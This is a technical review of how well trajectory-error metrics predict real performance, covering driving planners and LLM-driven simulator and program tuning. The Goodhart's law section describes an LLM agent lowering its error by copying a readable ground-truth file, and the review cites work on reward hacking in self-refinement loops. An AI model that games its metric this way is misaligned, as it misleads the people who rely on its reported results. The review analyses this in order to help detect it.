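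Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to leave a square at any point along a 10 m exit. A program that ignores the pedestrian's motion and always guesses the middle has an average final error of 2.5 m. If it instead spreads 20 guesses evenly along the exit, the closest is only 12.5 cm off on average. A second program uses the pedestrian's past motion to make one guess that is typically 50 cm off, and repeats it 20 times. Best-of-20 scoring counts only the closest guess, so it ranks the second program far behind the first. But a robot that had to act on one guess would be much better off with the second program, because a guess picked at random from the first program's 20 is off by about 3.3 m on average.

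The Waymo paper also uses a version that averages the errors of all the guesses, weighted by the probability the program gave each one. With equal probabilities, the spread of guesses in the example would score 3.3 m. But the user sometimes needs a spread. At a fork, a single guess down the middle is wrong whichever way the pedestrian turns. Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that a self-driving car benefits from varied predictions at a busy crossing and from accurate ones on a quiet highway.

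### Programs that do not know they are lost

Many tracking programs output an uncertainty estimate along with each position. A vehicle can use that estimate to decide how much room to leave around an obstacle, but trajectory error does not account for it.

Rønning and colleagues proposed in September 2026 to score the position and the stated uncertainty together. They use strictly proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score only to a program whose stated distribution matches what actually happens, so neither false confidence nor excessive caution pays off. One such rule is the logarithmic score. For a single coordinate with error $e$ and a stated standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

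$$\mathrm{LogS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right)^2+\ln\sigma+\frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi ,$$

and lower is better. The first term punishes errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty, and the second punishes vagueness. In the paper's example, a robot is off by 2 cm at every step. If it states a standard deviation of 2 cm, it scores 2.1. If it states 2 mm, it scores 49. The root mean square error is 2 cm in both cases.

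The four programs they tested track a laser scanner, and three of them also use motion sensors. Across 67 recordings, the stated covariances (which describe the expected size and direction of the error) were too small by two to seven orders of magnitude. On one recording, the settings of one program, Fast-LIO2, implied a precision of about 0.7 mm in each direction, while its track was accurate to about 6 cm. The researchers trace this to the programs calculating certainty from the number of matched laser points and a fixed noise setting, without accounting for how badly the scan fits the map.

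This matters for a refinement loop because an agent might tune the noise setting. When the researchers varied the settings, the stated precision rose without a matching fall in the error on 22 of 23 recordings. Scoring only the ATE would therefore do little to distinguish a well-calibrated setting from a wildly overconfident one. The proposed score would distinguish them, but it still depends on the alignment and so far covers only position, not orientation.

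### Accurate paths and bad driving

Research on self-driving cars offers the most direct evidence on whether a low trajectory error goes with good performance. In an open-loop test, a program plans a path for a recorded scene, and a script compares that path with the one a human drove. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the planned path, so a small mistake changes the program's next input.

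In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight programs that predict the movements of other road users. They connected them to two different planners, which choose the car's own path, and rated the driving for safety, comfort and speed. The ADE on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with driving quality. The ADE measured in the simulator, where other road users react to the car, correlated with it much better. By their calculation, the lack of these reactions in the fixed dataset accounted for 77% of the discrepancy with one planner and 70% with the other.

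Computing time, which trajectory error doesn't measure, accounted for some of the rest. When the simulator ran in real time, the best driving came from a predictor that assumes everyone keeps moving at a constant velocity. It took a millisecond per prediction, while the slowest predictor took about a quarter of a second.

Two papers on nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator, found a similar split between planners' open-loop and closed-loop results. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners in closed loop. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also found that learned planners did better in open loop and a rule-based planner did better in closed loop. But it warns that the simulated traffic follows a rule similar to that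 planner's, which may have given the planner an unfair advantage.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between ADE and closed-loop score. In the first stage of the paper's own test, the planner drives for four seconds from a recorded starting point. In the second, it plans from computer-generated views at positions around the human driver's endpoint, and the positions closest to the planner's own endpoint count most. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop score, perhaps because the second stage tests whether a planner can recover from a deviation.

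Da and colleagues found that lower error went with worse driving across 9,059 scenes. The correlation between accuracy (the negative of the ADE) and driving quality was between −0.34 and −0.40 for the three predictors they tested. This may not mean that lower error makes driving worse, because the correlation compares different scenes, and fast, open traffic may produce both larger prediction errors and quicker journeys whichever predictor the car uses. Their own measure, which rewards varied predictions in risky scenes, correlated positively with driving quality, but only at 0.18 to 0.27.

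Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for complete driving systems. For seven of them, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop score, which is not significant (p = 0.43). Recalculating it from the seven pairs of values in their table gives −0.14. Both figures indicate a weak tendency for systems with lower error to drive better. But with only seven systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the data cannot rule out a fairly strong relationship. They therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the two measures are uncorrelated.

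The same paper found a correlation of 0.90, across eight systems, for an open-loop score based on collisions, leaving the road, and progress along the route. A fixed recording can evidently be informative when the score measures more of the goal. One system had the best safety ratings of the eight but came fifth in closed loop, apparently because it drove so cautiously that it was penalized for being slow.

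The table gives all correlations with the same sign, so that a positive number means that a better score went with better driving.

| Study | What it compared | Low displacement error | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* | 83 planners | close to 0 | 0.89 |
| Da and colleagues | 9,059 scenes, three predictors | −0.34 to −0.40 | 0.18 to 0.27 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 systems (8 for the alternative) | 0.36 reported, 0.14 from their table | 0.90 |

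Correlations across different systems don't show what would happen if someone changed one system's path and nothing else. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) made almost exactly this change in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*. They kept the end point of each planned path and smoothed the points in between. For a driving model called VaVAM, this reduced the ADE by 3 cm and raised the closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6. For another model, UniAD, the ADE increased by 3 cm, but the closed-loop score still rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

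This is because ADE measures the error at each point separately. Suppose a plan has one point every tenth of a second, and the points lie alternately 10 cm ahead of and 10 cm behind the correct position. The ADE is 0.1 m, but to follow the plan, the car would have to accelerate and brake at 40 m/s², about four times gravitational acceleration. A plan that lies 10 cm ahead at every point has the same ADE and is drivable. In VaVAM's original plans, 44% of the points broke at least one limit on the car's motion, and after smoothing none did.

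Zhang and colleagues also found that plans from drives that ended in a collision lay closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 m away) than plans from completed drives (2.0 m). That comparison is rougher, because a car that crashes early meets different situations from one that finishes the route. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the mismatch also arises because open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives. For example, displacement error rises when a car passes a parked van a little later than the human did, even though that is not a mistake.

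The Waymo paper, however, found that displacement error and the number of closed-loop failures fell together as the training budget grew. Its models shared one design, came in many sizes, and were tested in 30-second simulations. The paper suggests that earlier studies found no link because they compared systems that differed in many ways at once. This is reasonable, and successive versions of one program in a refinement loop may be closer to Waymo's family of models than to unrelated systems. But a drive also counted as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver, which is partly a measure of displacement. Larger training budgets may also improve many abilities together, whereas an agent that edits code to lower one number may improve only that number.

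Trajectory error can also be a better measure than error in the control commands. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) converted predicted steering, throttle and braking into paths, and errors in those paths matched closed-loop success better than errors in the separate commands.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, all of which can affect trajectory error.

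Regressional Goodhart is the selection bias from the tracking example, in which the winner's score was lower than its true error. Luck can cause this, but so can a flaw in the measurements. If the camera's clock runs slightly behind the reference system's, the candidate with the lowest error may be one that happens to compensate for the delay, even with unlimited recordings.

In extremal Goodhart, a measure correlates with the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. A low ATE is a good sign among ordinary tracking programs. But a program that reports only two distinct positions can get an ATE of zero, because an alignment that fits scale can place any two distinct points exactly on any other two.

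Causal Goodhart arises when the measure and the goal share a cause. A well-calibrated camera makes both the path and the map of the room accurate, so an accurate path tends to come with an accurate map. An agent that smooths the path after the map is finished can lower the trajectory error without changing the map.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure, as when a competition entrant submits a program that prints a leaked copy of the true path. An LLM agent can do the same without hostile intent. If its instructions mention only the error and the true path is in a file it can read, copying the file is a very effective way to follow those instructions. This is a form of hard-coding, which means writing the answers to particular cases into a program instead of a general rule.

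As with the angle of the block, more scenes would not expose the two-position program or the smoothed path.

### When further optimisation makes things worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage from optimising against a flawed score grows. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large model's ratings in place of human ones and trained smaller models to imitate them. They then optimised a language model's answers to get high ratings from one of the small models. As optimisation continued, the small model's rating kept rising, but the large model's rating rose at first and then fell.

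In the simplest version, best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the small model picks one. The gain in the large model's rating followed roughly

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}} .$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write, $\alpha$ describes the initial benefit and $\beta$ the harm that builds up. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, which takes about 150 answers. The gain returns to zero at $d=4$, which takes about 24 million. Picking from independent samples therefore moves the answers away slowly as the number of samples grows. A refinement loop can move them much further in far fewer attempts, because each candidate builds on the best one so far. The formula for $d$ does not apply to such a loop.

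Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same general pattern, with quality rising and then falling, in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, largely prevented the fall under best-of-$n$ by combining several reward models and giving weight to the more pessimistic ones. All of this work concerns learned ratings of text. Trajectory error is calculated exactly, so odd inputs don't produce nonsensical distances, and there is no reason to expect the same values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Quality could still peak and then fall as the error is optimized, and an engineer who watches only the score would not notice.

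The peak does not require training the model's weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one LLM edit an essay over several rounds while a second instance of the same model gave feedback and a rating. The judge's ratings went up, but human ratings stagnated or fell. The gap depended on the size of the model and on how much of the conversation the editor and the judge shared. The result shows that this can happen with fixed weights, but the models are now more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to how often current models do it. A script that computes distances is safer than an LLM judge because it does not share the agent's blind spots, but that protection would be lost if the agent itself judged whether a simulated motion looked right.

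### While the errors are still large

Trajectory error is still useful. If a simulated block stops 12 cm short of the real one, almost any change that brings it closer will also make the simulator more useful for any purpose. Among the seven systems in Wang and colleagues' table, the one with by far the largest displacement error, 1.70 m, also had the lowest driving score. The other six had errors between 0.73 and 1.01 m, and the one with the smallest error had the lowest driving score of the six. One outlier is weak evidence, but these results are what we would expect if trajectory error can identify a poor system but cannot rank several decent ones.

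The clearest way to tell when the score has stopped being a good guide is to test a few candidates from early, middle and late rounds on the task itself. For the turning block, this means letting the gripper try to pick it up. If successful grasps rise from 20 to 80 out of 100 while the error falls from 10 cm to 3 cm, and then stay at 80 while it falls to 1 cm, the last 2 cm of improvement did not help grasping. A drop from 8 to 7 successes out of 10 would not mean much, because ordinary variation between attempts could easily produce it.

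Some signs that an improvement may not carry over to new scenes can be checked without extra experiments. Rønning and colleagues note that popular datasets publish the recorded path without its uncertainty. If the recorded positions are accurate to 2 cm, a fall in error from 1.5 cm to 1.2 cm may mean that the candidate has started to reproduce mistakes in the recording. An improvement is also suspicious if it appears under only one scoring method, for example with whole-track alignment but not with alignment on the first pose, or on the mean but not on the worst scene. A fall in error is suspicious too if it comes with fewer reported positions or with accelerations that the vehicle could not achieve.

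## Do simulator parameters tuned by an agent hold in new conditions?

To test whether tuned parameters hold in new conditions, an engineer can freeze them, change the push or the motor command, and compare the simulated path with a new recording. Only some of the studies in which an LLM tunes the parameters have done this. Their results suggest that the parameters hold in conditions close to those used for tuning. There is much less evidence that they hold in very different conditions, or that they hold better than parameters tuned by an ordinary optimiser.

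### One push, then a different one

Cherian and colleagues tested LLMPhy, their loop for fitting a simulator to recorded motion, mainly on the TraySim dataset, which includes a test of transfer to new conditions. Each of its 100 simulated problems starts with a video of a pusher striking a tray of bottles, wine glasses and martini glasses at a fixed speed. The loop fits twelve values: the friction, inertia, stiffness and damping of each type of object. A simulation using these values then predicts which of five objects will stay upright when the same types of object are arranged differently and the push is different. The score is the overlap between the predicted and actual sets of upright objects.

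The tuning carried over. When the researchers supplied the correct arrangement, random parameters scored 50.8%, while the best of 30 random settings, chosen for the lowest error on the film, scored 72.0%. CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that draws batches of settings and shifts its next draws towards the best ones, scored 75.8%. The LLM loop scored 77.3% to 79.8%, depending on the model. Each fitted score has a reported spread of 3 to 5 points, so the gain over random parameters is well beyond noise, but the LLM loop's lead over CMA-ES may be noise.

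The paper reports that lead as about 7 points when another model has to work out the arrangement from images, but this comparison changes both the tuning method and the image-reading model. CMA-ES scored 59.7% with GPT-4o reading the images, and the LLM loop scored 66.3% with the stronger GPT-4.1. With GPT-4o reading the images in both cases, the loop scored 62.0%, a lead of 2.3 points.

Reducing error on the film did little to improve predictions for new arrangements. In long runs, CMA-ES reached a lower trajectory error than the LLM, but extending its search from 30 rounds to 100 raised its score on the new arrangements only from 59.7% to 60.7%.

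The fitted values were also far from the true ones. The LLM's friction coefficients were off by 0.30 on average, in a range from 0.1 to 1. If the true values were spread evenly over that range, guessing 0.55 every time would have given a smaller average error, about 0.23. Under the same assumption, guessing 5 every time for damping, which ranged from 0 to 10, would have been off by 2.5 on average, while the LLM was off by 2.9. The parameters could therefore predict which glasses fell without being close to correct, presumably because several combinations produce similar falls. Success on one new arrangement is thus a weak reason to trust them in a scene where, for example, friction alone decides the outcome.

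A second simulated dataset used spheres and cubes, and the loop had to predict which objects would collide. Given the correct arrangement, the loop got 88.9% of the problems exactly right, compared with 77.8% for both CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation (which builds a statistical model of how the error depends on the parameters and uses it to choose the next setting). Random parameters scored 81.0%. According to the appendix, these results come from 10 sequences, so the LLM's lead is about one problem.

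The test on real objects used two boxes on a tray, a light cereal box and a heavier camera box. The LLM, CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation fitted the tuning video about equally well, but the LLM's parameters gave lower errors at other push speeds, for example when fitted at 0.1 metres per second and tested at 0.2. For one box, which weighed about 18 grams, the LLM loop estimated 8.7 or 12 grams, depending on the model, while CMA-ES estimated 0.76 and Bayesian optimisation 49. This fits the idea that textbook knowledge helps the LLM choose a plausible setting among the many that fit one video equally well. Two boxes are too few to establish this idea, but if it is right, the benefit would appear mainly on held-out scenes, which few studies have tested.

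### What the model contributes to the fit

A loop that keeps only improvements will lower the error even if its suggestions are poor. In *Swim2Real*, Qiu, Walker and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of keeping only improvements. Their robot is a 60 cm soft fish that swims by bending its tail. The simulator has 16 unknown parameters: five coefficients for water forces, the length of the motor's arm, and the stiffness and damping of each of five tail joints. An overhead camera recorded nine markers along the body while the fish swam at eight frequencies.

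To score a candidate, the software simulates all eight frequencies, which takes about 13 seconds. It aligns the simulated and filmed paths by head orientation and starting point, then averages the distance between matching markers over all frames and frequencies. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives videos with the markers drawn in, the errors for each marker and frequency, the current parameters, and the results of its earlier proposals. It returns a diagnosis, such as a tail that bends too much, and a new set of parameters.

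The software treats this proposal as a direction and tries up to three step sizes. Suppose the best candidate so far has a joint stiffness of 2.0 and a drag coefficient of 1.0, and the model proposes 1.2 and 1.4. The software tests those values first. If the error does not fall, it tries going half the way, to 1.6 and 1.2, and then a quarter of the way, to 1.8 and 1.1. It keeps the first step that lowers the error. If none does, it rejects the proposal and includes the failure in the next prompt. Each test uses up one of 40 simulator evaluations.

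In the first study, the software accepted 97 of the model's 242 proposals. For 46 of those 97, the full step had not lowered the error but a smaller one did, so the model's proposals were often in the right direction but too large.

Two controls used the same step sizes and the same 40 evaluations:

- The random control drew a direction at random in the 16-dimensional space of parameters.
- The permuted control asked the model for a proposal, then shuffled the changes among the parameters and flipped their signs at random. In the example, the model lowers the stiffness by 16% of its allowed range and raises the drag by 4%. The permuted version might instead raise the damping of another joint by 16% and shorten the motor's arm by 4%.

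Comparing the original with the permuted control would show whether the model contributes more than a sensible step size. If the control did worse, the model's choice of which parameters to change, and in which direction, must carry information.

The main measure was the best error so far, averaged over all 40 evaluations, which rewards early progress. Suppose two runs start at 200 mm and drop to 50 mm, one on the 5th evaluation and the other on the 35th. Their averages are 65 mm and 177.5 mm, even though both runs end with equally good simulators.

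The first study used 15 random starting points and was inconclusive. The model's directions lowered the average by 46.7 mm compared with random ones and by 34.9 mm compared with permuted ones, but the p-values, corrected for two comparisons, were 0.12 and 0.08. The researchers then ran a preregistered replication with 50 new starting points. The differences were 63.4 mm and 53.2 mm, with both p-values below 0.00001. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gave similar results on 24 starting points.

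The replication left out eight starting points where at least one method did not finish. The full method failed to finish on 6 of the 50 starting points, the permuted control on 5 and the random control on 2, so leaving these out could make the full method look better than it is. But the omissions are unlikely to explain the result. The full method won 34 of 41 comparisons against random directions and 32 of 41 against permuted ones. If it had lost all eight missing comparisons against each control, it would still have won 34 and 32 of 49.

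The advantage over ordinary optimisers is less clear, especially at the end of a run. These are the averages from the 15-start study, which also included an adapted version of Vid2Sid, the earlier method for the robotic finger and tentacle:

| Method | Best error so far, averaged over the run (mm) | Final error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Vid2Sid, adapted to the fish | 74.1 | 52.1 |
| Swim2Real | 93.5 | 59.9 |
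| Bayesian optimisation | 114.2 | 60.8 |
| CMA-ES, batches of 6 | 124.7 | 54.7 |
| Permuted directions | 128.4 | 60.5 |
| Random directions | 140.2 | 92.7 |

CMA-ES started slowly but ended with a lower mean error than Swim2Real, and even the permuted control nearly matched Swim2Real's final error. These means are imprecise because a few bad runs affect them strongly. Swim2Real's median final error was 46.7 mm, but two of its 15 runs ended above 100 mm. In the replication, Swim2Real's final error was 25.2 mm lower than the random control's and 16.0 mm lower than the permuted control's, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data. The safest conclusion is that the model's suggestions speed up the fit, which matters most when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

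Vid2Sid did better than Swim2Real on both measures, perhaps because it got a new proposal from the model at almost every evaluation. That is the most obvious difference between them, with Vid2Sid using 39 proposals per run and Swim2Real using 16.1.

### Frequencies left out of the tuning

None of these comparisons tests transfer, because the score that guided the search covered all eight frequencies. Fitting all eight with one set of parameters rules out a setting that suits only one frequency, but it gives little evidence of how well the parameters would fit a ninth. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) likewise requires one set of parameters for a silicon etching simulator to serve all the fitting conditions of a manufacturing recipe.

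The fish study included one smaller experiment that withheld some frequencies from tuning. From eight new starting points, the researchers tuned the simulator at nominal frequencies of 0.50, 1.00, 1.50, 2.00 and 2.25 Hz. Only these five supplied the scores, videos and history, and the best candidate was chosen on them alone. The researchers then froze the parameters and tested them once at 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 Hz. Swim2Real had a mean error of 53.1 mm at these three frequencies, compared with 65.4 mm for Bayesian optimisation and 102.2 mm for random directions. It beat random directions from 7 of the 8 starting points and Bayesian optimisation from 6.

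The paper gives no significance test for these wins, but the counts are enough for a sign test. If two methods were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning from any starting point. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1, in either direction, would then be 18/256, or about 0.07. For 6 to 2, it would be 74/256, or about 0.29. The sign test ignores the size of each win, which the paper's 95% interval for the mean difference takes into account. That interval excludes zero for random directions (16.5 to 104.0 mm in Swim2Real's favour) but includes it for Bayesian optimisation. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the model's directions beat random ones at the withheld frequencies, but little evidence that they beat an established optimiser.

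A comparison with runs tuned on all eight frequencies, using the same number of evaluations, is more encouraging. Those runs had a mean error of 61.6 mm at the three test frequencies, so including those frequencies in tuning brought no measurable advantage. The comparison doesn't set a strict upper limit on what tuning could achieve, because those runs also had to fit the other five frequencies. But if Swim2Real had badly overfitted its five tuning frequencies, it should have done worse at the test frequencies than runs that were tuned on them.

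All three withheld frequencies lie between fitted ones, so this is a test of interpolation, which an incorrect simulator can pass. Suppose the drag on a body grows with the square of its speed, from 1 unit at 1 metre per second to 2.25 units at 1.5, but the simulator assumes a straight line. A line through both points is only 4% too high at 1.25 metres per second, but at 3 metres per second it gives 6 units instead of 9. A test at a frequency well above 2.25 Hz, or during a turn, would be more likely to expose this kind of error in the fish simulator.

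The runs from all eight starting points used the same fish and recordings, so they show how much the outcome depends on where the search begins but do not count as tests on eight scenes. The researchers had already worked with those recordings while developing the method, so the test frequencies may have influenced its design. New recordings of the same fish would avoid this problem, and a second fish would be a broader test.

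In ten trials, the real robot fish replayed motor commands from a simulator without feedback and moved 0.38 m on average in the direction it had first faced. However, the control policies behind these commands came from an earlier simulator, so the trials do not test the parameters that Swim2Real fitted. They show that the robot can carry out commands from a simulator, which is all that Qiu and colleagues claim.

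### New motions for a finger and a tentacle

The earlier Vid2Sid study had a more demanding transfer test than the fish study, although it was smaller in other respects. Qiu and colleagues chose four motor commands at the corners of the allowed range and ran each three times on the real robot. The tuning loop did not use recordings of these runs. The tentacle was tuned only at 0.15 Hz, so motion at any other frequency is outside the fitted data.

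Each method started from the same three sets of random parameters and had ten rounds. The five conventional optimisers used only the numerical error, while Vid2Sid's vision-language model also had the paired videos and the record of earlier rounds. Vid2Sid had the best average rank across the settings on the held-out motions. Average rank doesn't measure the size of its lead, and three starting points give little idea of how much the results vary.

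The small budget of ten rounds also suits a method that starts with some knowledge of physics. The Bayesian optimiser in the fish study, by contrast, spent its first ten evaluations on random settings before it began to model the error. In Vid2Sid, CMA-ES partly made up for the small number of rounds by testing a whole batch of settings in each one. Ten rounds may be realistic when every round needs a robot and a camera, but the methods could rank differently with 100 rounds.

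Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop on simulated recordings whose true parameters they knew. Vid2Sid recovered these parameters with a mean relative error under 13%, compared with 28% to 98% for the other methods. LLMPhy was much less accurate on its trays, but it had to infer twelve parameters from a single push, while the finger and the tentacle had only four each and moved back and forth repeatedly. The simulated test also had no camera noise or missing physics, so it shows how well the method works when the simulator is right.

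The simple drag model may not be the only reason every method's error stayed high under water. In that test, all the methods kept the stiffness, density and other body parameters that Vid2Sid had found in air, and tuned only three parameters of the water. If a wrong stiffness had compensated for some other fault in air, it would have limited every method equally under water. Tuning the body parameters again in water would help distinguish the two explanations.

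Results differ on how much of the record of earlier attempts the model should see. The Vid2Sid researchers got lower errors on new motions when they removed that record. Cherian and colleagues found the opposite in a small test on ten problems, where the score was 56.4% with the full record and 51.1% with only the last attempt. The difference shrank to 2 points when they supplied the correct arrangement. *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (2026) describes a system that clears the model's context after every computationally intensive simulation but keeps a log of the results and the agent's own notes in files. No one has yet compared these options on enough held-out scenes to show which transfers best.

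### A close fit with nothing held out

*Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of loop to a problem unrelated to motion, using an LLM to tune a model of anal cancer in men with HIV. "Grey-box" means that the source code can be inspected but the joint effect of the parameters is still hard to predict. The LLM adjusts ten parameters to match a published curve of cancer incidence by age. Each parameter is the yearly probability, for one age group, that a precancerous lesion disappears without treatment.

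After each run, the LLM received the total error, the signed difference for each age group and the record of earlier attempts. It also had a short summary of the simulator's code. If the simulation produced too few cancers among men aged 60 to 64, the LLM could lower the probability that lesions disappear around that age. The optimisers received only the total error and had to discover such relationships by trial. This comparison is a fair test of the complete methods, but it does not separate the advantage due to the LLM's reasoning from the advantage due to richer feedback.

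The LLM needed 16 simulations, compared with 110 for BAxUS, a form of Bayesian optimisation designed for many parameters. Its median squared error was about 27 times lower, so its typical deviation from the curve was about five times smaller. But each run took four to seven times as long on the researchers' computers, because the LLM was slow and the simulation was fast. Needing fewer simulations would matter more if each simulation took several minutes.

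The study tuned the model on the whole incidence curve and held nothing out, so the reported errors measure only the fit to that curve. According to the log of one run, the curve covers eight age groups, from 40–44 to 75–79, while the model has ten adjustable probabilities. With more adjustable numbers than target values, a nearly perfect fit is not surprising and is weak evidence that the probabilities are right.

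The fitted probabilities were clearly suspect because they jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, even though the incidence curve matched closely. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues then required that the probability of a lesion disappearing never rise with age. They stated this rule to the LLM in a sentence and used separate code to reject any proposal that broke it. The jumps disappeared, but the LLM's squared error became more than ten times larger, and BAxUS did slightly better than the LLM. Selecting parameters by error alone would therefore have favoured the implausible version.

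This matters because the model is meant to compare screening programmes. Screening helps by finding lesions that would otherwise have lasted, so its estimated benefit at each age should depend on how often lesions disappear by themselves. Two sets of probabilities that produce the same incidence curve could therefore make different programmes look best. The plausibility rule makes the fit more credible, but testing the fit would require data not used in tuning, such as how common the lesions are at each age.

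### Leaving the numbers to another algorithm

In *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025), an LLM writes the structure of a simulator, such as which stages a disease has and how patients move between hospital beds. A conventional algorithm, rather than the LLM, then fits the parameters, and the LLM revises the structure after reading a summary of the remaining errors. The researchers tried this on an epidemic, a supply chain and a hospital, using data from simulators they had designed by hand.

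The final test started from held-out states and measured the distance between the predicted and true distributions of what happened next. On the epidemic task, G-Sim's distance was 0.35 or 0.41, depending on the fitting algorithm, while the best competing method, a neural network, had 3.30. The choice of algorithm mattered far more on the hospital task. The distance was 5.2 with a method that estimates a range of plausible parameter values, but 101 with an evolutionary search for a single best setting, about the same as the 102 from the LLM's first draft without any fitting.

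Holt and colleagues also tested the fitted simulator under conditions that were not in the tuning data. When they imposed lockdowns that cut the infection rate to between 5% and 30% of its normal value, the predicted infections still followed the true curves. They then used the simulator to choose the number of extra hospital beds and the start of a lockdown. They got the right number of beds but started the lockdown on day 15 instead of day 10, and the cost was about 12% above the true minimum.

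These changes are further from the tuning data than a fish swimming at an intermediate frequency is. A simulator with the correct structure can extrapolate this far. For example, one with an explicit infection rate can represent a lockdown even if none occurred in the data. But the epidemic and the supply chain were variants of well-known textbook models, so the LLM's training data probably included similar structures. It may not have included a similar model for a soft fish in turbulent water.

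## Do programs evolved on trajectory error work in new scenes?

An agent that writes a whole program has more room to overfit than one that sets a few parameters. *TrajEvo* tests most directly whether this happens, using an LLM to evolve programs that predict where pedestrians will walk. In places not used in the tuning, these programs beat the best hand-written rule on average but were less accurate than the best neural networks. On a completely new dataset, they beat the networks as well.

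### How the programs evolve

Each program receives the positions of everyone in a scene over 8 frames (3.2 seconds) and returns 20 guesses for the next 12 frames (4.8 seconds). The search starts from a program that assumes constant velocity, so each person repeats their last step and all 20 guesses are identical. In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight varied programs from this seed. The loop then repeats these steps:

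1. The software runs every program on the tuning scenes and records its score.
2. It picks pairs of parents, 70% of them at random from all the programs that ran successfully and 30% from those with the lowest error.
3. The LLM compares the better and the worse program of each pair and writes hints of up to 200 words.
4. Following the hints, it combines the pair's code into a new program.
5. It also rewrites one strong program, guided by lessons from earlier generations. The prompt asks for a version that differs significantly from the original.

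In step 5, the software draws a program from an archive of strong programs from all past generations, whereas many evolutionary searches would use the best program of the current generation. The draw uses a softmax, which in its usual form gives a program with error $J$ a probability proportional to $e^{-J/\tau}$. The researchers set the temperature $\tau$ to 1. If the formula uses the raw errors, programs with errors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 have probabilities of 39%, 35% and 26%, so an old program with nearly twice the lowest error still gets about a quarter of the rewrites. Rewriting older programs helps when every recent one is a variation on the same idea and small changes no longer improve it.

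Besides the score, the LLM receives a count of how often each of the 20 guesses per pedestrian came closest, which it could not work out from the score alone. In one example, the first guess was closest 67 times and the second 10 times, while some of the others were never closest. The LLM concluded that the first guess, a plain continuation of the current motion, was worth keeping.

More feedback helped on held-out data here, even though it also gives a loop more opportunity to overfit. The ADE, averaged over five held-out datasets, rose from 0.35 to 0.39 m when the researchers removed the totals, and to 0.44 m when they also removed the archive. About 70% of the first increase came from a single dataset.

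The August 2025 version of *TrajEvo* describes selecting programs by mean squared error. The May version used the weighted sum of ADE and FDE instead, and its results were almost the same, with an average ADE of 0.36 m. Both versions print the same program as the best for one of the datasets, so it is unclear which measure was used to select it.

### Five datasets, one left out

ETH-UCY is a standard collection of five pedestrian datasets. The researchers evolved programs on four of them and tested on the fifth, repeating this so that each dataset was held out once. They ran the evolution ten times and reported the average result, which avoids selection bias because it estimates how well another run would do.

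The table gives the ADE in metres for the best of 20 guesses. The simple rule is CVM-S, which makes varied guesses around constant velocity and had the lowest average error of the seven hand-written rules. The neural network is MoFlow, the most accurate of eight.

| Held-out dataset | Constant velocity (the seed) | Best simple rule | Evolved programs | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
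| Hotel | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Univ | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Zara1 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Zara2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The evolved programs did better than their starting point on every held-out dataset, so the improvement carried over. But three quarters of their advantage over the simple rule comes from ETH. On Univ, Zara1 and Zara2 the advantage is only 1 or 2 cm, and the standard deviation between runs was typically 2 to 6 cm. If results are normally distributed and the average advantage is 2 cm, 16% to 37% of programs would do worse than the simple rule. An engineer who evolves one program for a new street therefore can't count on it beating the rule.

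The researchers don't report the errors on the four tuning datasets, so the transfer gap is unknown. The programs may have overfitted somewhat and still beaten the seed.

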